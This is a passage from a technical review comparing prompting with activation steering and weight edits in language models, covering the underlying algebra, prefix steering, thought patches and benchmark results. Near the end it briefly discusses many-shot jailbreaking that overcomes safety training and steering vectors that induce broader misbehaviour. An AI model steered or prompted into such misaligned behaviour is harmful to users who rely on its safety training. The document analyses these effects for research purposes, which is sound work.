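| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 2.4 |

The shifted token comes much closer than the constant for the other two queries, though it is not exact. Its attention mass depends on the query, as a prompt's does.

### How far the match extends

The match still holds when the query changes, provided the change is perpendicular to two vectors: the difference between the keys of $p$ and $t$, and the vector that the shift adds to the key of $t$. Such a change does not alter the relative masses of $p$, $t$ and the shifted $t$. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, the query can therefore vary freely in at least 126 dimensions.

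Most queries may still not match exactly, because a random change of query almost always has some component along the two harmful directions. That component is typically about $\sqrt{2/128}$, or one eighth, of the change's length. A 50-token prompt can have 51 harmful directions, which raises the fraction to about 63%. With 127 prompt tokens, there may be no harmless directions left.

Zhu and Zhu also prove a limit on the error. If $\rho$ is the query's distance from the set where the match is exact, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two value vectors, the error for one prompt token is at most

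$$\frac{D\,\big(2\,\|k_p - k_t\| + \|W_K r\|\big)}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\;\rho$$

where $r$ is the shift. The limit can be far above the actual error. In the example it allows an error of 7.2 for the queries 0 and 2, where the actual errors are 0.5 and 0.32.

The proof treats a single head with fixed hidden states, but in a real layer all the heads read the same shifted hidden state. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head case in which each head has its own exact shift but no single shift works for both. The output matrix can sometimes cancel the errors of different heads, so a common shift may exist even if it does not match each head individually.

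Measurements on the language model OLMo 3 7B followed the predicted trends. In one test with 100 examples, Zhu and Zhu added four prompt tokens, then fitted a shift for one input token and three generated tokens to imitate the prompt's effect. When they changed the query, the error was very small within the matching set and grew with distance from it. The proof leaves out the normalization and position encoding in the model's attention, so it did not guarantee this agreement. But Zhu and Zhu changed the queries artificially, and the test does not show how far the queries of successive words in ordinary text lie from the set.

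Adding the same steering vector at more token positions tended to increase the error, much as lengthening the prompt did.

### Steering only the first few tokens

The theory led Zhu and Zhu to ask whether steering needs to continue throughout a response. A prompt comes before the response and can still influence all of it, so a short intervention at the start might do the same. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds a vector at the last prompt token and sometimes at the next few tokens, then stops. (It is unrelated to prefix tuning.)

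They tested it on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In three of the five tasks, the model had to refuse harmful requests, write positively or write politely. In the other two, it had to end its solution to a math problem with the answer in a LaTeX box or in plain text. They measured general ability with multiple-choice questions for the first three tasks and by whether the answer was correct for the two math tasks.

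Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, with less damage to general ability. It also affected the format of final answers, which the model wrote long after the steering had stopped. Prompting did well on positive tone, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control than prompting over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models prefer to box their answers, and that prompting is less effective than steering at overriding such a preference.

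The comparison may be somewhat unfair to continuous steering, because Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for additive steering, each ten times the last, and a strength in between might have worked better. But they found similar results with a second method, which sets the angle between the hidden state and the steering direction instead of adding a vector.

*Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (2026) also restricts steering to a few tokens, with vectors trained to act only on the prompt. The hypothesis is that fewer interventions do less damage to a model's knowledge and reasoning.

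Strong steering at one token can partly replace weak steering at many. Zhu and Zhu prove that if the steering vector hardly affects attention scores, the strength required at the one token depends on how much attention each token gets. If two steered tokens get one quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength. On OLMo 3 7B, they compared single-token steering with steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1. Of the single-token strengths they tried, the one calculated from the attention weights gave the attention output closest to that of steering all 128 tokens.

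Zhu and Zhu used ordinary difference-of-averages vectors in the behavioral experiments because the shifts from the proof depend on the prompt and the query. The behavioral results therefore do not test the exact match. For safety prompts on OLMo 3 7B, the difference-of-averages vectors and the proof's shifts had positive cosine similarity at every layer tested, described in the paper's appendix as partial alignment.

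Zhu and Zhu state that their analysis does not establish that prompting and steering are equivalent when a model generates text freely. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. The word itself may have led to the refusal, since an unsteered model that had already written "Sorry" might well have continued the same way. Or the brief intervention may have left a lasting change in the hidden states. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but one could do so by giving the steered model's opening words to an unsteered copy and comparing how the two continue.

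## Tests of replacing the context with one fixed vector or matrix

A prompt shifts some tokens much more than others, so one fixed vector or matrix cannot reproduce its effect on every token. Least squares gives the closest vector, the closest matrix, and the remaining error for each.

### The best fixed vector

Let $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ be the context shifts at one layer for $n$ query tokens, and let $\bar\delta$ be their mean. For any fixed vector $r$,

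$$\frac1n\sum_i \|\delta_i - r\|^2 = \frac1n\sum_i \|\delta_i - \bar\delta\|^2 + \|\bar\delta - r\|^2$$

because the cross terms add up to zero. Only the last term depends on $r$, and it disappears when $r = \bar\delta$. The best fixed vector is therefore the mean shift, and its squared error is the variance of the shifts.

In the earlier example with two prefix tokens, the shifts for the two queries were $(-3.2, 1.6)$ and $(-3.2, -1.6)$, so their mean is $(-3.2, 0)$. Each shift has a squared length of 12.8 and a squared distance from the mean of 2.56, or 20% of that length, so using the mean as the fixed vector recovers 80% of the context's effect by this measure. But the missing 20% contains the entire difference between the two shifts. If a later layer treats a positive second coordinate as "yes" and a negative one as "no", the fixed vector indicates neither answer, because its second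 coordinate is 0.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* uses this result to justify the common practice of making steering vectors from averaged activations. The result applies directly if the two averages are taken over the same text, with and without the context. It also concerns only the distance between hidden states, and a small error in an important direction can change the output more than a large error in another direction.

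### The best fixed matrix

In the rank-one theorem, the update for query token $i$ has to turn the MLP's input without the context, $a_i$, into $W\delta_i$. A fixed matrix $M$ should do this as well as possible for all the tokens, so we minimize

$$\sum_i \|M a_i - W\delta_i\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$M Z = \sum_i W\delta_i\, a_i^\top, \qquad Z = \sum_i a_i a_i^\top$$

If $Z$ is invertible, multiplying by $Z^{-1}$ gives the only solution. $Z$ is invertible exactly when the vectors $a_i$ span all $d$ dimensions, which takes at least $d$ tokens. With fewer tokens, many matrices have the same lowest error, and they differ in how they act on directions orthogonal to every $a_i$. For a single token, the smallest of these matrices is the rank-one update. Adding a ridge penalty, a multiple of $\|M\|^2$, to the error also makes the solution unique.

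A thought patch combines the mean vector with this matrix. *Transmuting prompts into weights* emphasizes that the matrix is a sum of rank-one updates, like those used in model editing. But any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, and with enough tokens this matrix can have full rank.

The two-prefix example shows what the matrix adds and how it can go wrong. Let $W$ be the identity, and let each token's hidden state equal its query vector, so that the residual connection gives the MLP a different input for each query. The table fits the queries $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and then tries a third:

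| Query | MLP input | True shift | Vector | Matrix | Vector and matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(5,0)$ | $(-3.2, 1.6)$ | $(-3.2, 0)$ | exact | exact |
| $(0,1)$ | $(4,1)$ | $(-3.2, -1.6)$ | $(-3.2, 0)$ | exact | exact |
| $(1,1)$ | $(5,1)$ | $(-3.43, 0)$ | $(-3.2, 0)$ | $(-3.84, -1.28)$ | $(-3.2, 0)$ |

The matrix is perfect for the queries used to fit it but worse than the vector for the new query. The method in the last column starts from the mean shift and adds the smallest matrix that accounts for the deviations from it, which works well for all three queries. A thought patch lacks this benefit because its vector goes into the output bias and the matrix has to fit the MLP's input shifts by itself.

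### Which contexts should suit a fixed change

Each head's shift, $\lambda\,(o_P - o_X)$, is nearly constant if the gate, the context's own output $o_P$ and the input's own output $o_X$ hardly vary. If only $o_X$ varies, the shift is

$$-\lambda\, o_X + \lambda\, o_P$$

This is a fixed matrix ($-\lambda$ times the identity) applied to the head's own output, plus a fixed vector. It is exact, but a vector alone would not be. An instruction such as "Translate into English" might come close to this case.

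A list of facts is different because the model has to retrieve the entry each question is about, so $o_P$ changes with the question. A matrix can still store a short list if the questions give the MLP linearly independent input vectors. But rewording a question changes those vectors, and a fit to the original vectors is little evidence of how the matrix will act on the new ones. Worked examples with different labels pose a similar problem.

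The formula covers the shift that one layer adds. For the shift accumulated since the start of the model, *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) derives a third term, $(1-\lambda)(o'_X - o_X)$, where $o'_X$ is the head's output from the input tokens in the prompted run. This term reflects changes that the context made to those tokens in lower layers. Nothing guarantees that it is constant or linear, so whether a fixed change works in a deep model has to be tested experimentally.

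### Adding calibration queries in a toy model

Dherin and colleagues tested the fixed matrix on a one-block transformer trained on linear regression. They used the same set of examples as the context throughout, fitted the matrix to between 1 and 100 calibration queries, and tried it on 100 new queries without the context.

With few calibration queries, the matrix fitted those queries but did badly on new ones. As the number rose to 100, the patched model's outputs on new queries approached those of the prompted model, and the gap in performance between calibration and new queries narrowed. So one matrix can approximately replace the whole context in this test.

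The task suits the method unusually well because the right answer, $w\cdot x$, is linear in the query's input, and a matrix can represent a linear rule. A context with a different $w$ would need a new matrix.

### Thought patches in Gemma

*Transmuting prompts into weights* moves from regression to written instructions, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. The procedure records the original model's attention outputs on an instruction, an input and the answer, then runs the model on the same text without the instruction. At each layer in turn, it computes the least-squares matrix and the mean difference between the two runs' attention outputs, adds them to the weights (sometimes scaled down), and keeps these patches in place while processing later layers. Later patches can therefore correct for errors left by earlier ones.

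These are the results on inputs that the procedure had not used for fitting:

| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Rewriting toxic comments: toxicity | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Rewriting toxic comments: similarity to reference | 68.1% | 62.2% |
| French words to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
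| Spanish words to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Countries to capitals | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples. That is far too few to determine the matrix, since Gemma's vectors have over a thousand entries and these runs used no ridge penalty. The patches probably worked on new problems because those problems had the same format as the examples and so produced similar vectors. The 100% is the best test result over ten fitting steps, measured on 20 problems for each of five random seeds.

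The toxic comments scored 90.5% for toxicity before rewriting, so the patch and the instruction both removed nearly all of the toxicity. The lower similarity to the reference rewrites suggests the patched model kept less of the original meaning. A low toxicity score alone therefore does not show that the patch reproduces the instruction's effect.

The result for capitals does not fit the simple prediction, because the instruction is the same for every country and the model already knows many of the answers. The patch for capitals used only five examples, half as many as for translation. Capitals also had to match exactly, whereas the translation percentages measure similarity according to the language model BERT, so a wrong word could earn partial credit. This means the gap between the two tasks may be smaller than it looks.

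Another experiment put invented dictionaries in the context, with between 1 and 32 entries, and asked for the value of a key. The calibration questions used three wordings, such as "the value of M["key"] is". The test then used either the same wordings or three new ones, such as asking what M stores under that key:

| Entries | Same wordings | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
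| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

With the dictionary in its prompt, the original model answered every question in the calibration wordings correctly. The study reports no such score for the new wordings, so they may be somewhat harder. But the algebra predicts this growing loss for a matrix fitted to particular vectors. Even the 91% is generous, because fitting used the answers to these questions. For the two largest dictionaries, the procedure also had to reduce each matrix to 40 principal components.

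*Transmuting prompts into weights* attributes the problem to overfitting and recommends better regularization. A stronger penalty could limit the damage on unfamiliar vectors, but it can't supply the information needed to match a reworded question to the right entry. Calibrating on many more wordings would address this more directly.

### Worked examples in five models

Woo and colleagues tested thought patches on labeled examples instead of instructions, using 12 classification tasks. They also tested their own method, Attention-Patching. The table shows average accuracy:

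| Model | No examples | Examples in prompt | Thought patch | Attention-Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 61.0% | 68.5% | 56.2% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.7% | 80.1% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5% | 78.6% | 70.8% | 80.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.0% | 82.8% | 77.2% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

On the three smallest models, thought patches did worse than using no examples. The effect varied greatly by task. On Llama, a thought patch raised accuracy on news topics from 58.8% to 74.6% but lowered it on science questions from 87.0% to 45.7%.

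Attention-Patching fits a vector and a matrix together, with a ridge penalty, to the change in each layer's attention output. It then adds the matrix to the output matrix $W_O$ and the vector to its bias. The fitted matrix acts on each head's output separately, so it can apply a different $-\lambda$ to each head. A thought matrix acts on the normalized sum of the attention output and the residual stream, where the heads are already mixed. That may explain part of the difference in accuracy, but the tuning also differed. Woo and colleagues chose the strength of their own patches on 100 validation items per task, but for thought patches they used the original settings, which were designed for instructions.

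They also tested the two parts of their patch separately on Llama. The best fixed vector alone scored 72.8%, slightly below the 73.5% without any examples. The matrix alone scored 80.6%, and both together scored 80.7%. The average shift at the attention outputs therefore provided none of the examples' benefit. This is good evidence for the prediction about labeled examples, and it agrees with Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, where constant vectors failed on many format instructions.

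A patched model can be more accurate than the prompted model without reproducing the prompt's effect. On a paraphrase task (MRPC), the examples in the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy from 68.4% to 42.7%, but the patched model scored 67.9%, whereas a faithful replacement would have shown the same drop. Because the method chose the patch's strength by validation accuracy, it could almost remove the effect of a context that hurt accuracy. The patches also used 25 calibration examples per class, compared with five per class in the prompt.

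Patching also helped with longer answers. On math word problems, patched Llama models averaged 70.3%, the same as with examples in the prompt and well above the 51.4% without them. At each layer, the patched models' hidden states were closer to those of the prompted run than the unpatched models' were. A fixed matrix can therefore keep much of a context's effect while the model writes many tokens, though these tests don't show how often the patched model would choose the same words as the prompted one.

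### From weight changes back to vectors

The same least-squares argument works in reverse, to convert a weight change into a steering vector. A change $\Delta W$ to a linear layer adds $\Delta W x_i$ to the output for input $x_i$. The best fixed vector is the average of these additions, $\Delta W\,\bar x$, which leaves an error of $\Delta W\,(x_i - \bar x)$. The conversion is accurate if the inputs hardly vary in the directions that $\Delta W$ acts on.

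Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, tested whether adding a fixed vector could replace a weight change in RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions. The task was to identify people's professions from short biographies. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular components from one MLP matrix raised accuracy from 64.5% to 71.9%. They then restored the original matrix, averaged the change that the removal had made to its output, and added that average to the output at every token. Accuracy was between 71.8% and 72.0%, depending on how much validation data they averaged over.

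So the variation between tokens contributed almost nothing to the accuracy gain. But this result covers only one weight change in one model on one dataset, and the two versions could be equally accurate while making different mistakes. The weight change also came from simplifying a matrix, not from a prompt, so its effect may vary less between tokens than a prompt's does.

In related work on image generators, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) replaces the weight changes from reinforcement learning with vectors that are the same for every prompt and token. The vectors can differ between stages of generation, but using one set throughout raised reward nearly as much as using two.

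Converting weight changes throughout a language model is harder, because their effects pass through nonlinear layers. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do this for LoRA updates. They calculate how fast each hidden state changes as the update's strength rises from zero, then average these rates over a set of inputs to get one steering vector per layer. This introduces two errors. The true effect may not grow in proportion to the strength, and the rate may vary between inputs. The average squared error from the second source is at most

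$$\frac{L^2 Q^2}{2}$$

where $L$ is the largest distance between two inputs and $Q$ limits how quickly the rate can change from one input to another. Kunda and colleagues also developed a way to merge several LoRA updates that keeps both errors small, and the merged updates gave more accurate steering vectors. A weight change can therefore be easier or harder to replace with a vector depending on how someone trains it, whereas an ordinary prompt's shifts follow from its words.

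## What an exact identity does and does not justify

Because the exact identities hold for any prompt the model reads, they cannot fail a test the way a thought patch can. It is therefore fair to ask whether we can learn anything about prompting from them.

### The objection that the algebra is trivial

For any two vectors $a$ and $b$, adding $b-a$ to $a$ gives $b$. If $a$ is not zero, adding $W(b-a)a^\top/\|a\|^2$ to a weight matrix $W$ gives a matrix that maps $a$ to $Wb$. Neither fact involves attention, language or learning. Innocenti and Achour's general formula gives a rank-one update for any two MLP inputs, so $b$ could come from a helpful instruction, a misleading one or a string of random characters.

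Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their exact rank-one updates exist for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, which can't follow instructions. The updates also exist for plain recurrent networks, which Dherin and colleagues describe as poor at in-context learning. The existence of an update therefore can't explain why some models learn from their prompts and others don't.

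The update is also not unique. *Paper notes*, a blog commentary on the theorem, points out that one vector equation can't determine a matrix. For a square matrix acting on 4,096-dimensional vectors, the equation puts 4,096 conditions on 16.8 million entries, and we can add any matrix $B$ with $Ba = 0$ without changing the output. In one dimension the update is unique, and the result becomes "a bit trivial". For example, if the attention output is 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the weight is 4, the update is $4 \times (3-2)/2 = 2$. Without the context, the new weight gives $6 \times 2 = 12$, the same as the original weight gives with it, $4 \times 3$.

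The commentary still recommends the theorem as a way to think about attention. *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, a post on Francesco Innocenti's website, praises it more strongly, calling the derivation "remarkably simple" and the result a long step towards understanding in-context learning. But an explanation of in-context learning has to distinguish contexts that teach the model something from contexts that don't, and the identity holds equally for both.

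### The replies

Dherin and colleagues call the weight update implicit and don't claim that a model computes it. They compare their approach to studying a step-by-step optimization method through continuous equations that the computer never solves. Goldwaser and colleagues write that proving weights can absorb a context does not imply that the transformer runs this algorithm. Both groups answer the charge of overclaiming by giving up any claim about mechanism.

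Goldwaser and colleagues also accept that infinitely many updates would work, and they give reasons for choosing theirs. Rank-one changes are minimal and easy to interpret, and spreading them over the layers keeps each one small. They prefer changing matrices to changing vectors because a matrix update affects only inputs with a component along one direction. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researchers rather than from the model, so a pattern in the updates is evidence about the model only if it also appears under a different choice of update.

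The identity has some content, since it fails for blocks that end in a normalization without a trainable scale, but Goldwaser and colleagues note that no real-world architecture has this design.

Dherin and colleagues consider the structure of the updates to be the substantive result: the updates track each context token's effect on the attention output and shrink as the context grows. But the size of each update depends only on activations and the original weights, so one could make the same measurement without mentioning weight updates. Averaging alone could produce the shrinking, so one would have to repeat the measurement on untrained transformers, as Deutch and colleagues did for the comparison with fine-tuning.

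Dherin and colleagues also point to a special case of their result in which the updates become gradient steps on a regression error. The forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects to the use of regression tasks in von Oswald and colleagues' work. The regression prompts pack each input and its answer into a single token, whereas a typical prompt for a GPT model lists questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals.

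The formulas may be more useful for steering than for explaining in-context learning. Five conclusions about steering seem to follow from them, but each needs evidence beyond the algebra.

### Imitating a prompt with a constant vector

If a prompt acts by shifting hidden states, adding a fixed shift should reproduce its effect. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested this causally. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?". They looked for a single fixed map that turns the last input token's hidden states under the first prompt into those under the second. The simplest map added a constant vector. Others also allowed rotation with uniform scaling, separate scaling of each axis, any affine map (a matrix plus a vector), or a small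 neural network. To test a map, they ran new inputs under the first prompt, replaced the hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model write its answer.

The results support constant vectors. The constant vector explained more of the change than any later refinement added, especially in early layers, and it moved the answers substantially towards the second task.

Adding a constant vector to every hidden state leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it can't regroup the inputs. Suppose two photos that each show two people have the states $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and a photo of five people has $(4,1)$. Whatever vector we add to all three, the second photo stays closer to the third than to the first. A matrix that divides the first coordinate by ten and multiplies the second by ten gives $(0,0)$, $(0.4,0)$ and $(0.4,10)$, which groups the photos by number of people.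 In the experiments, the affine map was the first to nearly recover the grouping that the second prompt produced, and the answers improved with it. The neural network added little beyond the affine map.

So one fixed affine map comes close to replacing an instruction at one layer, and a constant vector approximates it less closely. The experiment covered only instructions without worked examples and changed only one token's state.

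The choice of constant vector matters too. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the activations used to compute the vector. Across three models and four families of tasks, this substantially changed how often steering worked. The best activations came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the target behavior, not from text that merely contained it. The average shift over all tokens is the constant vector with the lowest squared error, but it may not be the best for steering behavior.

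### Sharing a mechanism with prompts

The exact replacement for a context changes a bias and a weight matrix. The bias change has the form of a steering vector, and the matrix change has the form of the rank-one edits researchers use to alter facts in a model. Dherin and colleagues suggest that these techniques therefore act on "the same fundamental mechanism that the model uses for self-adaptation". They also cite experiments in which researchers extracted a vector from worked examples and added it while the model answered a new question. The vector had much the same effect as the examples.

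The suggestion conflicts with their own definition, because a computation the model never performs can't be the mechanism it uses. The shared form is also weak evidence, since any change in a nonzero MLP input can be written in that form.

A successful edit also doesn't show where a model computes the behavior that the edit changed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied a method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method uses probes to pick the heads whose activations best separate true from false answers. With difference-of-averages vectors, steering these heads worked far better than steering random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible rank-one edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them,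 editing that single head worked as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of every attention layer, and none of the five had stood out in the probe results.

An edit can even change the output through a part of the hidden state that normally has no effect on it. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first records a fact that no later layer uses, and the second is always 0 in normal runs, although later layers would respond if it changed. Copying the whole state $(1,0)$ into a run where the state is $(0,0)$ has no effect on the output. Copying only its component along the diagonal gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

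*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes such illusions and shows that each one-dimensional patch of this kind implies a roughly equivalent rank-one weight edit. A rank-one edit can therefore change a fact that the edited weights never stored. This might explain why an edit's success often doesn't match where the fact appears to be stored, a problem raised in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers dispute the idle-route interpretation.

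Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that such tests are better judged against the effect of copying the whole state. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the other part is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which moves the output back by the same amount. On the CausalGym benchmark, a method that trains a direction to change the output typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. In their own experiments, training the same method to match the network's effect, instead of rewarding a larger one, removed most of the excess. By the same logic, if a steering vector brings out a trait more strongly than the prompted hidden state does at the same place, it is not just reproducing the prompt's effect.

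To test whether prompting and steering share a mechanism, researchers could find the heads and MLPs whose removal stops a prompt from working, then remove those above the steered layer from a steered model. If the mechanism is shared, steering should also fail, while removing the same number of random components should have little effect.

### Undoing a prompt by subtraction

For one token at one layer, subtracting the context shift removes the context's effect exactly. The best evidence that something similar works for behavior comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and added a steering vector for that persona with strength $m$. They modeled the log odds of an answer that fits the persona as

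$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and the other letters are fitted constants. In their Bayesian reading, steering changes the model's prior belief in the persona and the examples add evidence. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas.

The table uses made-up constants ($a=2$, $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$) to show what the formula implies:

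| Examples | Steering against the persona ($m=-1$) | No steering | Steering towards it ($m=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 9 | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Subtracting the vector increases the number of examples needed to change the behavior. With 16 examples, a strength of $-2$ brings the probability back to 2%, but with 64 examples, the same strength leaves it at 50%.

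The formula covers one yes-or-no trait, averaged over many questions. A prompt also carries facts, a format and a topic, and canceling its effect on one trait need not cancel the rest. The effects of examples and steering could also add up in the log odds even if the two acted through different parts of the model. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples worked less well than those from single questions when scaled to equal length.

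The attention formula gives two further reasons to doubt that subtracting the average shift removes the prompt's effect. In the earlier one-token example, the prefix shifted three queries by $(-3,3)$, $(-2,2)$ and $(-1,1)$. Subtracting the average, $(-2,2)$, leaves $(-1,1)$ at the first query, where part of the prompt's effect remains, and $(1,-1)$ at the third, where the correction overshoots. The prompt's keys and values also remain, so later layers can attend to them again.

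A full test would leave the prompt in place, subtract the prompt's vector, and compare all the next-token probabilities with those from a run without the prompt. The test should include a request to repeat the prompt, because a model that can do this after the subtraction still has access to the prompt's contents.

### Depth and duration compared with fine-tuning

A prompted model and a model with the exact weight updates give the same next-token probabilities, so no test of that one output can distinguish them. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, but that it does not explicitly encode the examples and that only experiments can characterize it fully.

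Learning in this sense need not last, because the stored weights are unchanged once the prompt is deleted. Dherin and colleagues see a "fundamental distinction" between attention, which adapts to each token, and fine-tuning, which is static. Goldwaser and colleagues warn that their updates break down if the model uses them to generate text freely, because the new tokens bring attention values that the updates were not made for.

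We also can't tell from the formulas how deep the change goes, because in exact arithmetic an update to the last block alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. Lampinen and colleagues' test on reversed facts showed that a prompt isn't always the shallower intervention.

To compare how long the effects of prompting and fine-tuning last, one could match a prompted and a fine-tuned model on some behavior, then test whether it persists in each after a contrary instruction, thousands of tokens of unrelated text, and a little training on another task. The earlier comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning mostly measured accuracy and generalization, which don't show how long a behavior lasts.

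### Carrying safety evidence from one method to another

If someone replaced a prompt with exactly equivalent activation or weight updates, every safety result about the prompted model's next-token probabilities would still hold. Practical steering vectors and fine-tuned weights are not exact replacements, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted suggests a more limited kind of transfer. It predicts how many examples are needed to make the persona more likely than not at a given steering strength, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the measured numbers across strengths. Measuring the effects of prompts and steering together can therefore help forecast many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long list of bad examples overcomes a model's safety training.

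The same formula shows why testing interventions separately is not enough, since two that each look tolerable alone can change the model's usual behavior together. In the table, nine examples alone give the persona a probability of 27% and steering alone gives 12%, but the combination gives 73%.

Reliability also differs between models and methods. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini, and that it typically worked at only one or a few layers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector meant for one purpose may make a model misbehave more broadly, and warns that steering vectors are "not automatically reliable". Testing a model with many prompts might miss such a failure, especially since strong steering can produce hidden states that no prompt can reach.

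To justify applying evidence about one method to another, researchers would need to get prompting, steering and fine-tuning to produce the intended behavior to the same degree, then run the same safety tests on all three. The items that fail under one method would have to predict which items fail under another; similar average scores would not be enough.

### What the identities supply

The identities are more useful as a source of targets for steering methods. A steering method should reproduce exactly the shift that the context produces at each token and layer, and Heyman and Vandeputte trained theirs on such targets.

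Cheng and Kriegeskorte also use the context shift to measure error. They divide the squared error that remains after applying a map by the squared error without the map, and subtract the result from 1. In the earlier example with shifts of 8, 1, 1 and 2, the constant vector explains 51% of the change by this measure, although the average relative error made it look worse than applying no vector.

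Neither measure shows whether the remaining error matters for behavior. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore inserted the second prompt's true hidden state into the run with the first prompt, as an upper limit on how well any map at that layer could do. If a steering vector falls well short of this limit, the problem is the vector. If the true state doesn't produce the second prompt's answers, changing one token's hidden state at one layer is not enough.

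Finally, the formulas predict that constant steering should fail where the shifts vary widely, as with a list of facts or a prompt that has to regroup inputs. Researchers can estimate this variation before steering by measuring the shifts on a sample of texts and calculating the fraction of their total squared length that the average shift doesn't explain. Constant vectors should do worst on the tasks where this fraction is largest, but later layers can compensate, so researchers would still have to test the predicted ranking of tasks against the model's behavior.
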